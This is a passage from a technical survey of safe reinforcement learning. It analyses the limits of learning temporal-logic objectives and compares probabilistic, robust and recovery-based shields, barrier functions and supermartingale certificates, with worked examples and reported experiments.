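The proof uses two environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. In both, the agent starts in state $g$ and must reach $h$ while avoiding a dead end $q$. In the first environment, action 1 leads to $h$ with probability $p$ and action 2 leads to $q$ with probability $p$. Otherwise, the agent stays in $g$. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that always takes the action that leads to $h$ will reach it with probability 1, however small $p$ is, because it can keep trying forever.

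Until the agent has left $g$ at least once, its data look the same in both environments. Any policy eventually leaves $g$, and the action that leads to $h$ in one environment leads to $q$ in the other. The policy's chances of success in the two environments therefore add up to one, so it cannot be close to optimal in both. The probability of seeing no departure in $N$ tries is $(1-p)^N$, which leads to the lower bound

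$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the agent needs at least 230 samples if $p = 0.01$ and about 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. The agent doesn't know $p$, so no number of samples guarantees success. A simulator that can sample from any state does not help. When Yang and colleagues ran existing LTL learning algorithms on this example, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose as $p$ fell.

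The same environments show that the safety rule "never enter $q$" cannot be learned with this guarantee either. A shield avoids the problem because its designer states in advance which transitions are possible, so the agent would know at once which action can lead to $q$. The finite-data bounds for constrained MDPs do not conflict with the theorem, because they discount costs or use episodes of fixed length. Over 100 steps, a one-in-a-million transition occurs with probability at most 0.0001, so choosing the wrong action hardly matters.

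One way around the theorem is to set a deadline, which makes the formula learnable. Another is to accept whatever accuracy the data support, although an algorithm that does this may return an error bound of 1, which guarantees nothing.

A third approach assumes more about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) keeps the original meaning of LTL but requires the $\epsilon$-recurrence time as an extra input. This is roughly how long a run takes to settle, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, into the set of states it will keep visiting forever. Given this number, the algorithm needs only polynomially many samples.

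The difficulty now lies in the extra number, the recurrence time, which is about 3 million steps for $\epsilon = 0.05$ in the two-environment example with $p$ at one in a million. A user who knows only the smallest positive transition probability can calculate an upper bound, but with 10 states and a smallest probability of 0.1, that bound is about 740 billion steps. The algorithm also explores by treating any action it has not tried often enough as if it would certainly satisfy the formula. The guarantee therefore covers only the policy it returns, and the agent may break a safety rule many times while learning.

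Alur and colleagues instead change the meaning of the formula by discounting its operators. With a discount factor $\lambda$ below 1, "always safe" has value $1-\lambda^n$ if the first violation comes at step $n$, and 1 if there is none. "Eventually reach the goal" has value $\lambda^n$ if the agent first reaches it at step $n$. Discounted formulas can be learned with a PAC guarantee because events in the distant future have little effect on their value.

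Those distant events may be the ones the rule was meant to prevent. In the two-environment example, if $p$ is one in a million, an agent that always takes the wrong action is certain to enter $q$ eventually. With $\lambda = 0.99$, its discounted value for "never enter $q$" is still about 0.9999.

Discounting can also produce unintended behaviour when two goals conflict. Suppose a robot must make a delivery and always stay out of a restricted area, but the only route crosses that area. Under ordinary LTL, the robot cannot satisfy both requirements. Under the discounted version with $\lambda = 0.99$, the best policy is to stay out of the area for about 69 steps and then cross it as quickly as possible.

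## Shields that allow a small probability of failure

A shield that rules out every failure may block almost all of an agent's choices. Heck and colleagues tested an agent on a 5-by-3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, the agent fell into the pit with probability 0.125. An absolute shield lowered this to zero but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices. A user willing to accept a failure probability of 0.2 would not have needed this interference, because the unshielded agent was already below that limit.

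Likewise, when each step had a one-in-a-million chance of using double charge, the absolute shield kept the battery robot within one position of its charger. But a six-step trip to the far end and back would strand the robot at most about six times in a million.

The alternative is to set a limit $\nu$ on the probability that a run ever reaches a bad state. Unlike an absolute shield, this approach needs the transition probabilities. (Robust shields cover the case where the probabilities are uncertain.)

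### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, define the risk $R(s,a)$ of an action as the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve after taking $a$ in state $s$. Their delta-shield allows the action if

$$\delta\, R(s,a) \le \min_{a'} R(s,a').$$

With $\delta = 1$, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it allows all of them. If the safest action has a risk of 1%, $\delta = 0.5$ allows actions with a risk of up to 2%, and $\delta = 0.1$ allows up to 10%. The risk limit is relative to the safest action, so that a delta-shield always allows at least that action. A fixed threshold could block every action in states where all of them are dangerous.

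To calculate the risks, Jansen and colleagues counted how often the other agents made each move and estimated their movement probabilities from these counts. They built an MDP that contained only positions and left out the rewards, which made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model. In the arcade game Pac-Man and in a simulated warehouse with service robots, shielded agents committed fewer violations, performed better and needed far fewer training episodes than unshielded ones.

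The accompanying theorem guarantees only that the shield does not change the lowest achievable probability of failure in any state. This holds because the shield never removes the safest action. An agent can therefore still be as safe as it could be without the shield, but the theorem does not limit how often it fails if it chooses riskier actions.

Multiplying by $\delta$ also makes the delta-shield behave exactly like an absolute shield when the safest action has no risk. The right side of the condition is then zero, so any positive $\delta$ blocks every risky action. An additive version avoids this problem by allowing any action whose risk exceeds the safest action's by at most a fixed amount.

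### Small risks that pass every check

Suppose an additive shield allows an excess risk of 0.01, and at every step the agent can choose between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 0.01. The shield permits the risky action each time, so an agent that takes it for 100 steps fails with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows that adjusting the threshold does not solve the problem. A robot crosses a building in three stages, and its total probability of failure may not exceed 0.2. In each of the first two stages, it can take a shortcut that fails with probability 0.1 or a detour that never fails. The third stage fails with probability 0.1 whatever the robot does.

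| Shortcuts taken | Total probability of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| One | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.271 |

At each of the first two stages, the shortcut has a risk of 0.19 and the detour a risk of 0.1. A delta-shield with $\delta$ below about 0.53 therefore allows both shortcuts, which together exceed the limit. With a higher $\delta$ it blocks both, although either one alone would be acceptable. A fixed threshold of 0.2 for each action, as in TempestPy, also allows both, because each calculation assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards. To allow one shortcut but not both, the shield has to remember whether the robot has already taken one.

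### Why no shield can keep both guarantees

Absolute shields have two guarantees, correctness and minimum interference. Heck and colleagues extend both to a positive limit $\nu$:

- *Strong safety*: whatever policy the agent brings, the shielded policy fails with probability at most $\nu$.
- *Strong permissiveness*: the shield leaves every policy that already respects the limit unchanged.

For $\nu = 0$, the absolute shield has both properties. For every $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, they prove that some five-state MDP has no shield with both.

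The theorem covers shields with unlimited memory. A shield here is any rule that takes the full history of the run and the agent's probabilities for its next action, and returns the probabilities to use instead. The history includes the probabilities used at earlier steps, but not what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

In the proof, a run goes left or right from the start state with probability 1/2 each. On either side, the agent chooses between a harmless action, which ends the run safely, and a fatal one, which leads to failure. A policy is safe if its probability of failure is at most 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action on only one side fails with probability 0.5, so it is safe, but one that chooses it on both sides always fails.

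Suppose that some shield has both properties, and give it the policy that is fatal on both sides. There are two cases:

1. *The shield changes the fatal choice on the left.* Now give it the policy that is fatal on the left and harmless on the right. When the run goes left, the history and the proposed choice are the same as before, so the shield makes the same change. But this policy is safe, so the shield is not strongly permissive.
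2. *The shield leaves the fatal choice on the left alone.* To keep the total probability of failure within 0.5, it must then change the fatal choice on the right. Now give it the policy that is harmless on the left and fatal on the right. When the run goes right, the shield again receives the same information as before and makes the same change. This policy is safe too, so again the shield is not strongly permissive.

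The same argument works for any other limit $\nu$. Let $x$ be the smaller of $\nu/2$ and $(1-\nu)/2$. The start state leads to each side with probability $x$, straight to failure with probability $\nu - x$, and to safety the rest of the time. A policy that is fatal on one side fails with probability exactly $\nu$, and one that is fatal on both sides fails with probability $\nu + x$. For a limit of 1%, these probabilities are 1% and 1.5%.

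More memory or computing power would not help. Whether the fatal action on the left is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on the right, and a run that goes left does not show this. The difficulty disappears when the limit is zero, because any fatal action the run can reach is then unacceptable, whatever happens elsewhere.

### Assuming the best or the worst about other paths

Heck and colleagues define one shield that assumes the agent acts as safely as possible on paths the shield does not observe, and another that assumes the agent acts as dangerously as possible on them.

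Let $V_{\min}(s)$ and $V_{\max}(s)$ be the lowest and highest probabilities of failure that any policy can produce from state $s$. Let $Q_{\min}(s,p)$ and $Q_{\max}(s,p)$ be the same quantities after the agent has chosen its next action with probabilities $p$. If $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of reaching step $k$ of the current path, then

$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,p_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big),$$

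$$\text{incurred safety} = \sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k,p_k)\big).$$

The first sum measures how much the choices so far have raised the lowest achievable probability of failure, and the second measures how much they have lowered the highest. The optimistic shield allows a choice if the incurred risk is at most $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$. The pessimistic shield allows it if the incurred safety is at least $V_{\max}(s_0) - \nu$. When either shield blocks a choice, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

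In the three-stage example, the lowest and highest probabilities of failure are 0.1 and 0.271. With a limit of 0.2, the optimistic shield has a risk budget of 0.1, and the pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of 0.071. Suppose the robot tosses a coin between the shortcut and the detour at the first stage:

$$\text{incurred risk} = 0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.045,$$

$$\text{incurred safety} = 0.271 - (0.5 \times 0.271 + 0.5 \times 0.19) = 0.0405.$$

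The optimistic shield allows the coin toss because 0.045 is within the budget, but the pessimistic shield blocks it because 0.0405 is below the requirement. Blocking it is reasonable because the robot would fail with probability 0.2305 if it always took the second shortcut after the coin toss.

The optimistic shield would let the robot do this. Taking the second shortcut raises the incurred risk to 0.0855 if the coin gave the first shortcut, and to 0.09 if it gave the detour. Both values are within the budget of 0.1, because each calculation leaves out the robot's risk on the other path. The pessimistic shield forces the robot to take the first detour, which earns an incurred safety of 0.081, and then allows the second shortcut. The total probability of failure is 0.19.

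The optimistic shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe, meaning that the choices along any single path are consistent with some safe policy. This guarantee can provide very little protection. In the coin-toss proof, the optimistic shield allows the fatal action whichever way the coin lands, so the agent always fails even though the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5.

The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but only weakly permissive. It changes a choice only if the agent's choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy, as they often are. In the same example, it blocks the fatal action on both sides, so the agent never fails, even though some risk of failure is permitted.

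### Deciding in advance where to allow risk

A better shield for the coin toss could allow the fatal action on the left but not on the right. The total probability of failure would be at most 0.5, and the shield could not allow any other policy without becoming unsafe. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it has both properties. Allowing the fatal action only on the right gives another saturated shield. So does allowing it with probability at most $q$ on the left and at most $1-q$ on the right, for any $q$ between 0 and 1.

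Saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many of them, and none allows everything that the others do. Someone therefore has to decide where the agent may take risks. Heck and colleagues base this decision on the agent's own behaviour. Their offline method goes through a log of histories and choices:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next history and choice from the log, and provisionally allow that choice after that history.
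3. Calculate the highest probability of failure among all the policies that the shield would now allow.
4. Keep the permission if this probability is within $\nu$. Otherwise, withdraw it.

Every intermediate shield is safe, and the process converges to a saturated one, though possibly not in finite time. The order of the log matters, because an early permission that the agent rarely uses can take up risk that would be more useful elsewhere.

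An online version starts with no log and updates the shield after each episode, but must not update it during one. In the coin-toss example, a shield that starts afresh and updates at every step would allow the fatal action on whichever side the run takes. Allowing it on one side alone looks safe, but allowing it on both makes failure certain.

### How much more the agent can do

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on the slippery corridor, a power management problem and two drone delivery grids, the larger with about 87,000 states. For each task they tested three agents (one that ignored safety, a cautious one and a random one) with three limits, giving 36 combinations in total. The multiplicative delta-shield always behaved like an absolute shield, because every task had a policy with no risk. The additive version exceeded the limit in 12 combinations. The table shows results for the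 agent that ignored safety. The percentages are the expected share of its choices that each shield allowed in the first 50 steps.

| Task and limit | Failure without a shield | Absolute shield: allowed | Additive delta-shield: failure, allowed | Offline shield: failure, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.2 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 0.125, 73.5% | 0.125, 96.8% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 84.8% |
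| Small drone grid, 0.2 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 65.6% |
| Large drone grid, 0.2 | 0.912 | 16.0% | 0.139, 91.5% | 0.200, 74.3% |

On the large drone grid, the additive delta-shield happened to stay within the limit and restricted the agent less than the offline shield did. On the power management task, the same kind of shield blocked nothing, and the agent failed almost ten times as often as the limit permits. The offline shield is more dependable because its construction checks the total probability of failure.

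The optimistic shield did badly. On the large drone grid, its agent failed in 58.6% of simulated episodes, although the limit was 20%. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same share of choices as the absolute shield on every task.

The advantage of the offline shield shrinks when the limit is strict. On the small drone grid with a limit of 0.01, it allowed 21.8% of choices, barely more than the absolute shield. It also did not help the random agent there, even with a limit of 0.2. A likely reason is that a random agent rarely repeats a history, and each permission covers only one history. A version that gave permissions for states instead of histories allowed the random agent 81.2% of its choices, compared with 72.2% for the offline shield. But for the agent that ignored safety, this version lowered the share of allowed choices from 65.6% to 23.9%.

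Computing power was not an obstacle in these tests. The online shield could check at least 700 choices per second, and none of the constructed shields used more than 500 MB of extra memory. The offline shields required a million logged steps each, although most came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000.

### Carrying a risk budget in the state

Another approach adds the remaining risk budget to the state and lets the agent learn how to allocate it. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) applies this idea to limits on expected cost. A limit on the probability of failure is the special case in which failure has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and costs are not discounted.

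Their motivating example is in effect the one-decision problem from the discussion of Lagrange multipliers, where the best policy takes the costly action half the time and the free one otherwise. An absolute shield blocks the costly action. A budget for each run, as in *Saute RL*, also blocks it, because the action's cost of 1 exceeds the limit of 0.5. A shield that permits the best policy therefore has to work with probabilities.

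ProSh adds a budget $x$ to the state, which is the expected cost the agent may still incur. For every action $a$, the policy gives both a probability $p_a$ and a budget $y_a$ for everything that follows from taking that action. The shield uses $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the lowest expected cost achievable after the action. Ignoring discounting, it enforces two conditions:

$$y_a \ge Q(s,a) \quad\text{for every } a, \qquad\qquad \sum_a p_a\, y_a \le x.$$

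If a proposed budget is too small, the shield raises it to $Q(s,a)$. If the average budget then exceeds the limit, the shield mixes in the safest action until the average is within the limit. Suppose the policy in the example assigns probability 0.8 to the costly action. That action needs a budget of 1, so the average is 0.8, above the limit of 0.5. The shield keeps the proposal with probability 0.625 and otherwise takes the free action. The costly action then has probability $0.625 \times 0.8 = 0.5$, as in the best policy.

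After an action, each possible next state $s'$ receives the budget

$$x' = V(s') + \big(y_a - Q(s,a)\big),$$

where $V(s')$ is the estimated lowest cost from $s'$. Every next state therefore gets what it needs at a minimum, plus the same surplus.

Because ProSh learns its cost estimates from experience, it needs no model of the environment. The price is a weaker guarantee. If the estimates are wrong by at most $\Delta$ in any state and action, and the starting budget $x_0$ covers the estimated minimum, the expected discounted cost is at most

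$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. The experiments used $\gamma_c = 0.995$, which multiplies $\Delta$ by 400. An error of 0.025 would then permit an excess of 10, as much as the whole cost limit on four of the six tasks. Nobody can check $\Delta$ during training either, since it is the largest error over all states and actions, measured against an unknown optimum. The algorithm can allow for it by starting each episode with a smaller budget.

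The experiments covered simulated robots that had to run fast, circle an area or reach a goal. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that ProSh stayed within its limit on the two running tasks, and on the two circling tasks after a short initial period. On one of the goal tasks, they classify every algorithm they tested as unsafe except a version of *Saute RL*, which earned almost no reward. On one running task, the same version was safe and earned the most reward. The evidence for safety during training, from three training runs per task, is good on four tasks and mixed on the others.

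### What the policy must announce

Shields with a risk budget seem to escape the impossibility result, since they can guarantee safety without giving up the best policy. They can do this because they receive more information from the policy. The impossibility proof relies on the shield receiving the same information from two policies that differ only on the path not taken. If each policy has to divide its budget between the two paths before the coin toss, the shield can no longer receive the same information from both.

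A shield for a known model can require the policy to assign a budget to every possible next state. Each budget must be at least the lowest achievable probability of failure from that state, and the average budget must not exceed the current one. In the coin-toss example, the policy that is fatal only on the left assigns 1 to the left and 0 to the right. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts it. The policy that is fatal on both sides would have to assign 1 to each, and the shield rejects it because the average is then 1.

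Such a shield can allow every safe policy, because the policy can output its true probability of failure from each next state as the budget for that state. Whatever budgets the policy outputs, the probability of failure cannot exceed the initial budget, because the budget never rises on average and a run that fails ends with a budget of 1. Wrong budgets can restrict which actions the policy may take, but they don't weaken this bound.

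ProSh requires less than this. Its policy divides the budget among its actions, but the fixed rule above divides it among the random outcomes of each action. In the coin-toss example, both sides receive a budget of 0.5, so the agent can take the fatal action with probability at most 1/2 on either side. (This is the saturated shield with $q = 1/2$.) If the only reward were 1 for taking the fatal action on the left, the best safe policy would earn 0.5 on average, but ProSh could earn at most 0.25.

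The optimality theorem for ProSh therefore applies only to deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome and the budget does not need to be divided. For random environments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning a function that determines which next states get more of the budget.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), claims guarantees that preserve optimality as well as safety. The coin toss example shows that a shield built without knowledge of the reward can't always preserve the best return, even though this sounds like a weaker requirement than leaving every safe policy alone. To get the best return, the agent must always take the fatal action on whichever side has the reward. A shield that permits this for either side must also permit the policy that takes the fatal action on both sides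 and therefore always fails, unless the agent has to commit its budget before the coin lands.

This requirement makes a shield with a risk budget harder to add to a finished policy than an absolute shield. A policy trained without budgets does not output them, so someone has to calculate its probability of failure from every state it might reach and supply those numbers to the shield.

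## Shields and certificates when the dynamics are unknown or continuous

Shields with risk budgets need the exact probability of every transition, which designers rarely know. Designers may instead have samples, a simple controller they trust, or equations for a system whose state varies continuously. Each can support a guarantee, but only under further assumptions.

### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

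A robust MDP has a set of possible transition distributions for each state and action instead of a single one. A policy is safe in a robust MDP if it stays within the failure limit whichever distributions are the true ones. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use this idea to build shields from data. They sample every action in every state, calculate an interval for each transition probability, and construct a shield designed for the worst probabilities within those intervals.

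Suppose that an action led to failure in 20 of 1,000 samples, which gives an estimate of 0.02. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 1000}} \approx 0.043$$

on each side, so the upper end of the interval is about 0.063. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals instead. These come directly from the binomial distribution and are much narrower for rare events. Here the interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.031.

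The interval's width matters because risks add up over a run. Suppose the failure limit is 0.1 and the agent takes this action repeatedly. A shield that used the estimate of 0.02 would allow five uses. A shield that used the upper end of the interval would allow three if that end were 0.031, and only one if it were 0.063. If the true probability is 0.03, five uses would lead to failure in 14% of runs.

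The confidence intervals for the transition probabilities must all be correct at once, so each needs a higher confidence level. With 10 states and two actions there can be 200 transitions, so 95% confidence overall requires 99.975% confidence for each interval. The upper end of the interval from Hoeffding's inequality then rises from 0.063 to 0.087.

Transitions that never appear in the data are harder to handle. If 1,000 samples of an action never led to a pit, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval still allows a probability as high as 0.0037. At that probability, using the action 100 times would carry a 31% chance of ending in the pit. As with the LTL rules that cannot be learned, no finite sample can show that a transition is impossible, so the user must state either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. If that smallest probability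 is 0.01 and all 1,000 samples led to the same next state, the data are enough to exclude the pit.

### The worst-case shield

The shield first calculates a worst-case risk $\beta(s)$ for every state. This is 1 in a bad state, and elsewhere

$$\beta(s) = \min_a\, \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\, \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains all the distributions that fit the intervals. The agent picks the safest action, and an imaginary adversary then moves as much probability as the intervals allow to the most dangerous next states.

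As in the shields for known models, the agent divides its risk budget $y$ among the possible next states. Each budget $v_a(s')$ must now cover the worst-case risk $\beta(s')$, and the action probabilities $p_a$ must satisfy

$$\sum_a p_a \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v_a(s') \le y.$$

In the earlier coin-toss example, suppose the data show only that the run goes left with probability between 0.45 and 0.55. A policy that takes the fatal action only on the left could fail with probability 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5. The shield therefore allows the fatal action there with probability at most 0.91. If the coin is fair, the agent fails in 45% of runs, although the limit permits 50%.

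If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the argument for known models still applies, so the probability of failure is at most the initial budget (the soundness theorem). If we are 95% confident in the intervals, we can be 95% confident that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit.

Under the optimality theorem, the agent can match the return of any policy that is safe in the robust MDP if the shield uses the exact $\beta$ and the worst-case risk at the start is below the limit. With an approximate $\beta$, the theorem allows some loss of return. For example, if the error is at most 0.001, the starting risk is 0.01 below the limit, and undiscounted returns lie between $-B$ and $B$, the loss is at most $0.18B$. When the shield works with a simplified version of the state, the theorem also requires each simplified history to correspond to only one real history.

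The shield also blocks some policies that are safe in reality but unsafe in the worst case. A further theorem bounds the return lost this way, and the bound shrinks with more data, but extremely slowly. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, an action fails about 2% of the time, and the safest policy leaves a margin of 0.01 below the failure limit. The theorem then guarantees a loss of no more than about 2% of the range of possible returns only after more than a trillion samples of that action.

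The shields needed far less data in experiments with media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. Shields built as if the estimates were exact often broke the safety limit with small and medium samples. The robust shields stayed within the limit, and with more data their returns came close to those of a shield built from the true probabilities. With too few samples, some problems had no valid robust shield. However, each safety measurement used only 15 episodes. Even 15 episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure probability of up to 18%, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the theorem.

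The theorem also does not cover the sampling, which requires trying every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, before the shield exists. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled in a simulator, so on a real system the guarantee would depend on how closely the simulator matches that system.

### Handing control to a backup policy

A recovery-based shield lets the agent act freely as long as a trusted backup policy could still bring the system to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies this method to continuous systems with unknown dynamics. The user supplies a linear backup policy and an invariant set, a region in which the backup policy can keep the system forever, regardless of disturbances.

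A statistical model called a Gaussian process learns the dynamics. It predicts the next state and an uncertainty, which is larger where data are scarce. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and the backup policy then controlled the system for $N$ steps. The prediction for each step is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield permits the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

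Let $R$ be the probability that the system would eventually fail if the backup policy took over now. $R$ is zero in the invariant set, where every run starts. While the backup policy acts, $R$ stays constant on average. After a permitted action at step $t$, $R$ is on average no more than the step's risk limit $\epsilon_t$, so the action raises $R$ by at most $\epsilon_t$ on average. Since $R = 1$ after a failure, the probability of failure is at most the sum of the step limits. With a limit of 0.0001 per step and 1,000 steps, this bound is 10%.

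That argument assumes that the shield's checks are correct. This requires the Gaussian process to be well calibrated, meaning that its errors stay within a known multiple of its predicted uncertainty. The predicted distributions must also be close to Gaussian, because the method tracks only their means and covariances. Goodall supports the near-Gaussian assumption with measurements rather than a proof.

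The ellipsoids are also too small as printed, because their size is calculated from the one-dimensional normal distribution. For a cart-pole system with four state variables and a per-step limit of 0.001%, such an ellipsoid leaves out about 0.11% of the probability, over 100 times the intended amount. Using the correct distribution would make the ellipsoid about 25% wider in every direction and the shield stricter.

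At the end of training, the shielded agents had no safety violations on any of 10 tasks. They violated the constraints early in training, when the guarantee did not yet apply because the Gaussian processes were not calibrated. On a task that rewarded moving a cart at a target speed, the shielded agent received an average reward of 31, compared with 152 for CPO, which kept the pole up in 98% of episodes.

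The most difficult task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the learned policy never controlled it. The invariant set was too small to let the robot hop. Hopper's backup policy also came from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics, so the method still relied on some knowledge of the system it was supposed to learn.

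### Learning the backup policy as well

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli train the backup policy to minimize the probability of failure while a separate task policy learns to earn reward. The shield allows an action at step $t$ if, with the backup policy in control afterwards, the probability of ever failing is below $\epsilon_t$. When the shield rejects an action, the task policy learns to value that action at zero, which removes the incentive to keep proposing it.

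Their basic safety theorem states that the failure probability is at most $\epsilon$ if the backup policy's risk at the start is below $\epsilon$ and the step limits add up to at most $\epsilon$. These conditions are not quite enough. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 5% and a run has two steps, each with a limit of 2.5%. The first step fails 4.9% of the time whatever the agent does. At the second, a harmless action exists, but the task policy proposes one that fails 2.4% of the time, and the shield allows it. The total failure probability is then about 7.2%.

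By the argument with $R$, the correct bound is the backup policy's starting risk plus the sum of the step limits. This bound can be as high as $2\epsilon$ under the stated conditions. In the Gaussian-process version, the backup policy's starting risk is zero because every run starts in the invariant set, so the bound is just the sum of the step limits.

RECREG has three modes for problems with finitely many states. One calculates the risks from known transition probabilities. Another estimates the probabilities from visit counts, and its guarantee requires on the order of

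$$\Big(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

visits to every state-action pair. Here $H$ is a number of steps within which every unacceptable risk shows up, $\epsilon'$ is an error allowance below the step limit, and $\delta$ is a chance of error. With 100 states, $H = 10$ and a total risk of 5% spread over 100 steps, this is more than 40 billion visits per pair, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The guarantee does not protect the agent while it makes those visits.

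The third mode learns the risks directly, without a model. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that it converges, but convergence does not limit the number of failures during learning. A version for images and other complex inputs predicts violations with DreamerV3, a neural network that learns to simulate its environment. This version's safety depends on the accuracy of that simulation.

| Method | What the proof covers | What it takes as given |
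|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process shield | Every step once the model is calibrated | A backup policy with an invariant set, calibrated and nearly Gaussian predictions |
| RECREG, known probabilities | Every step of training | Exact transition probabilities |
| RECREG, estimated probabilities | Steps after enough visits, with a stated confidence | The detection horizon $H$ and visits to every state-action pair |
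| RECREG, no model | The limit of training | The same horizon and unlimited updates |
| RECREG with neural networks | Nothing without an accurate model | Accurate predictions of states and violations |

In small environments, both learning modes reached the desired safety level in almost all cases, with exceptions mostly in the larger ones. In Seaquest, the neural-network version earned more reward than two methods built on DreamerV3 and had a low violation rate. One of the two rules required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, keep enough oxygen and avoid being hit. An unconstrained agent also rarely broke this rule, because the rule largely describes good play.

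RECREG's step limits are simpler than a budget for every next state but give the agent less freedom. The simplicity can help. When both methods knew the true probabilities, RECREG earned more reward than a shield with full risk budgets on all four tasks, for example 26.3 compared with 19.0 on a grid with bombs. The budgets add so many choices to each action that the agent had difficulty learning to use them.

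### Control barrier functions

Continuous systems have infinitely many states, so a shield cannot list the safe ones. A control barrier function describes them with a formula instead. It is a function $h(x)$ that is non-negative exactly on the states where the system should stay. If the controller always chooses actions for which

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

for some constant $\gamma > 0$, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, so a system that starts with $h \ge 0$ never leaves the safe set. For example, let $h$ be a robot's distance from a wall and $\gamma$ be 0.5 per second. The robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second from 4 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away.

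For many systems, the condition is linear in the action, so a computer can quickly find the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed. This computation doesn't depend on how the agent learns.

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use barrier functions to enforce deadlines. They write their rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for real-valued signals with explicit time windows. In one experiment the rule is

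$$\mathsf{G}_{[0,210]}\,\mathsf{F}_{[0,90]}\,(\text{charger}_1 \vee \text{charger}_2),$$

which means that at every time from 0 to 210, the robot must reach one of two chargers within the next 90 steps. The chargers move, and the robot does not know their future paths.

If a robot must reach a charger by a deadline, the barrier function is the time left minus the longest time the trip could take. Suppose the deadline is in 60 seconds, and the charger is 20 metres away and can move at 0.5 metres per second. If the charger moves directly away the whole time, the robot has to cover 50 metres. If the robot can travel at 1.1 metres per second and disturbances can slow it by 0.1 metres per second, the trip takes at most 50 seconds, so the barrier function equals 10 seconds. The robot can explore until this value gets low, and then the controller steers it towards the charger.

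Physical limits can make the barrier condition impossible to satisfy, so the controller may relax it by an amount $\varepsilon$ at a high penalty. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the barrier function then stays above $-\varepsilon/\gamma$, which limits how late the robot can be. But the controller computes $\varepsilon$ at each step, so the theorem gives no limit in advance. The proof also omits the disturbance's effect on how fast the barrier function changes. In the example, where $\gamma = 0.1$ per second, the disturbance alone could make the robot about one second late.

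During training, the robots satisfied the charging rule in 99.56% of cases. They satisfied a harder rule, with two additional moving targets, in 95.2%. Most violations were late arrivals. The learning algorithm needs no model, but the controller assumes a robot that can immediately move in any direction, so the theorem does not apply to a car that has to turn first.

### How a supermartingale limits the probability of failure

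With random disturbances, a barrier condition may be impossible to satisfy with certainty. A supermartingale certificate bounds the probability of failure instead. Suppose a function $V$ is never negative, does not rise in expectation from one step to the next, is at most 1 in every starting state, and is at least 100 in every unsafe state. Then the system reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 1%.

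To prove this, stop each run when it first enters an unsafe state, and let $T$ be the time when that happens. Because $V$ does not rise in expectation, its average after $t$ steps is still at most 1. The runs that have already become unsafe contribute at least 100 each to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. Hence

$$100\,\Pr(T\le t) \le \mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{\min(t,T)})\big] \le V(x_0) \le 1.$$

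This holds for every $t$, so the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most 1/100.

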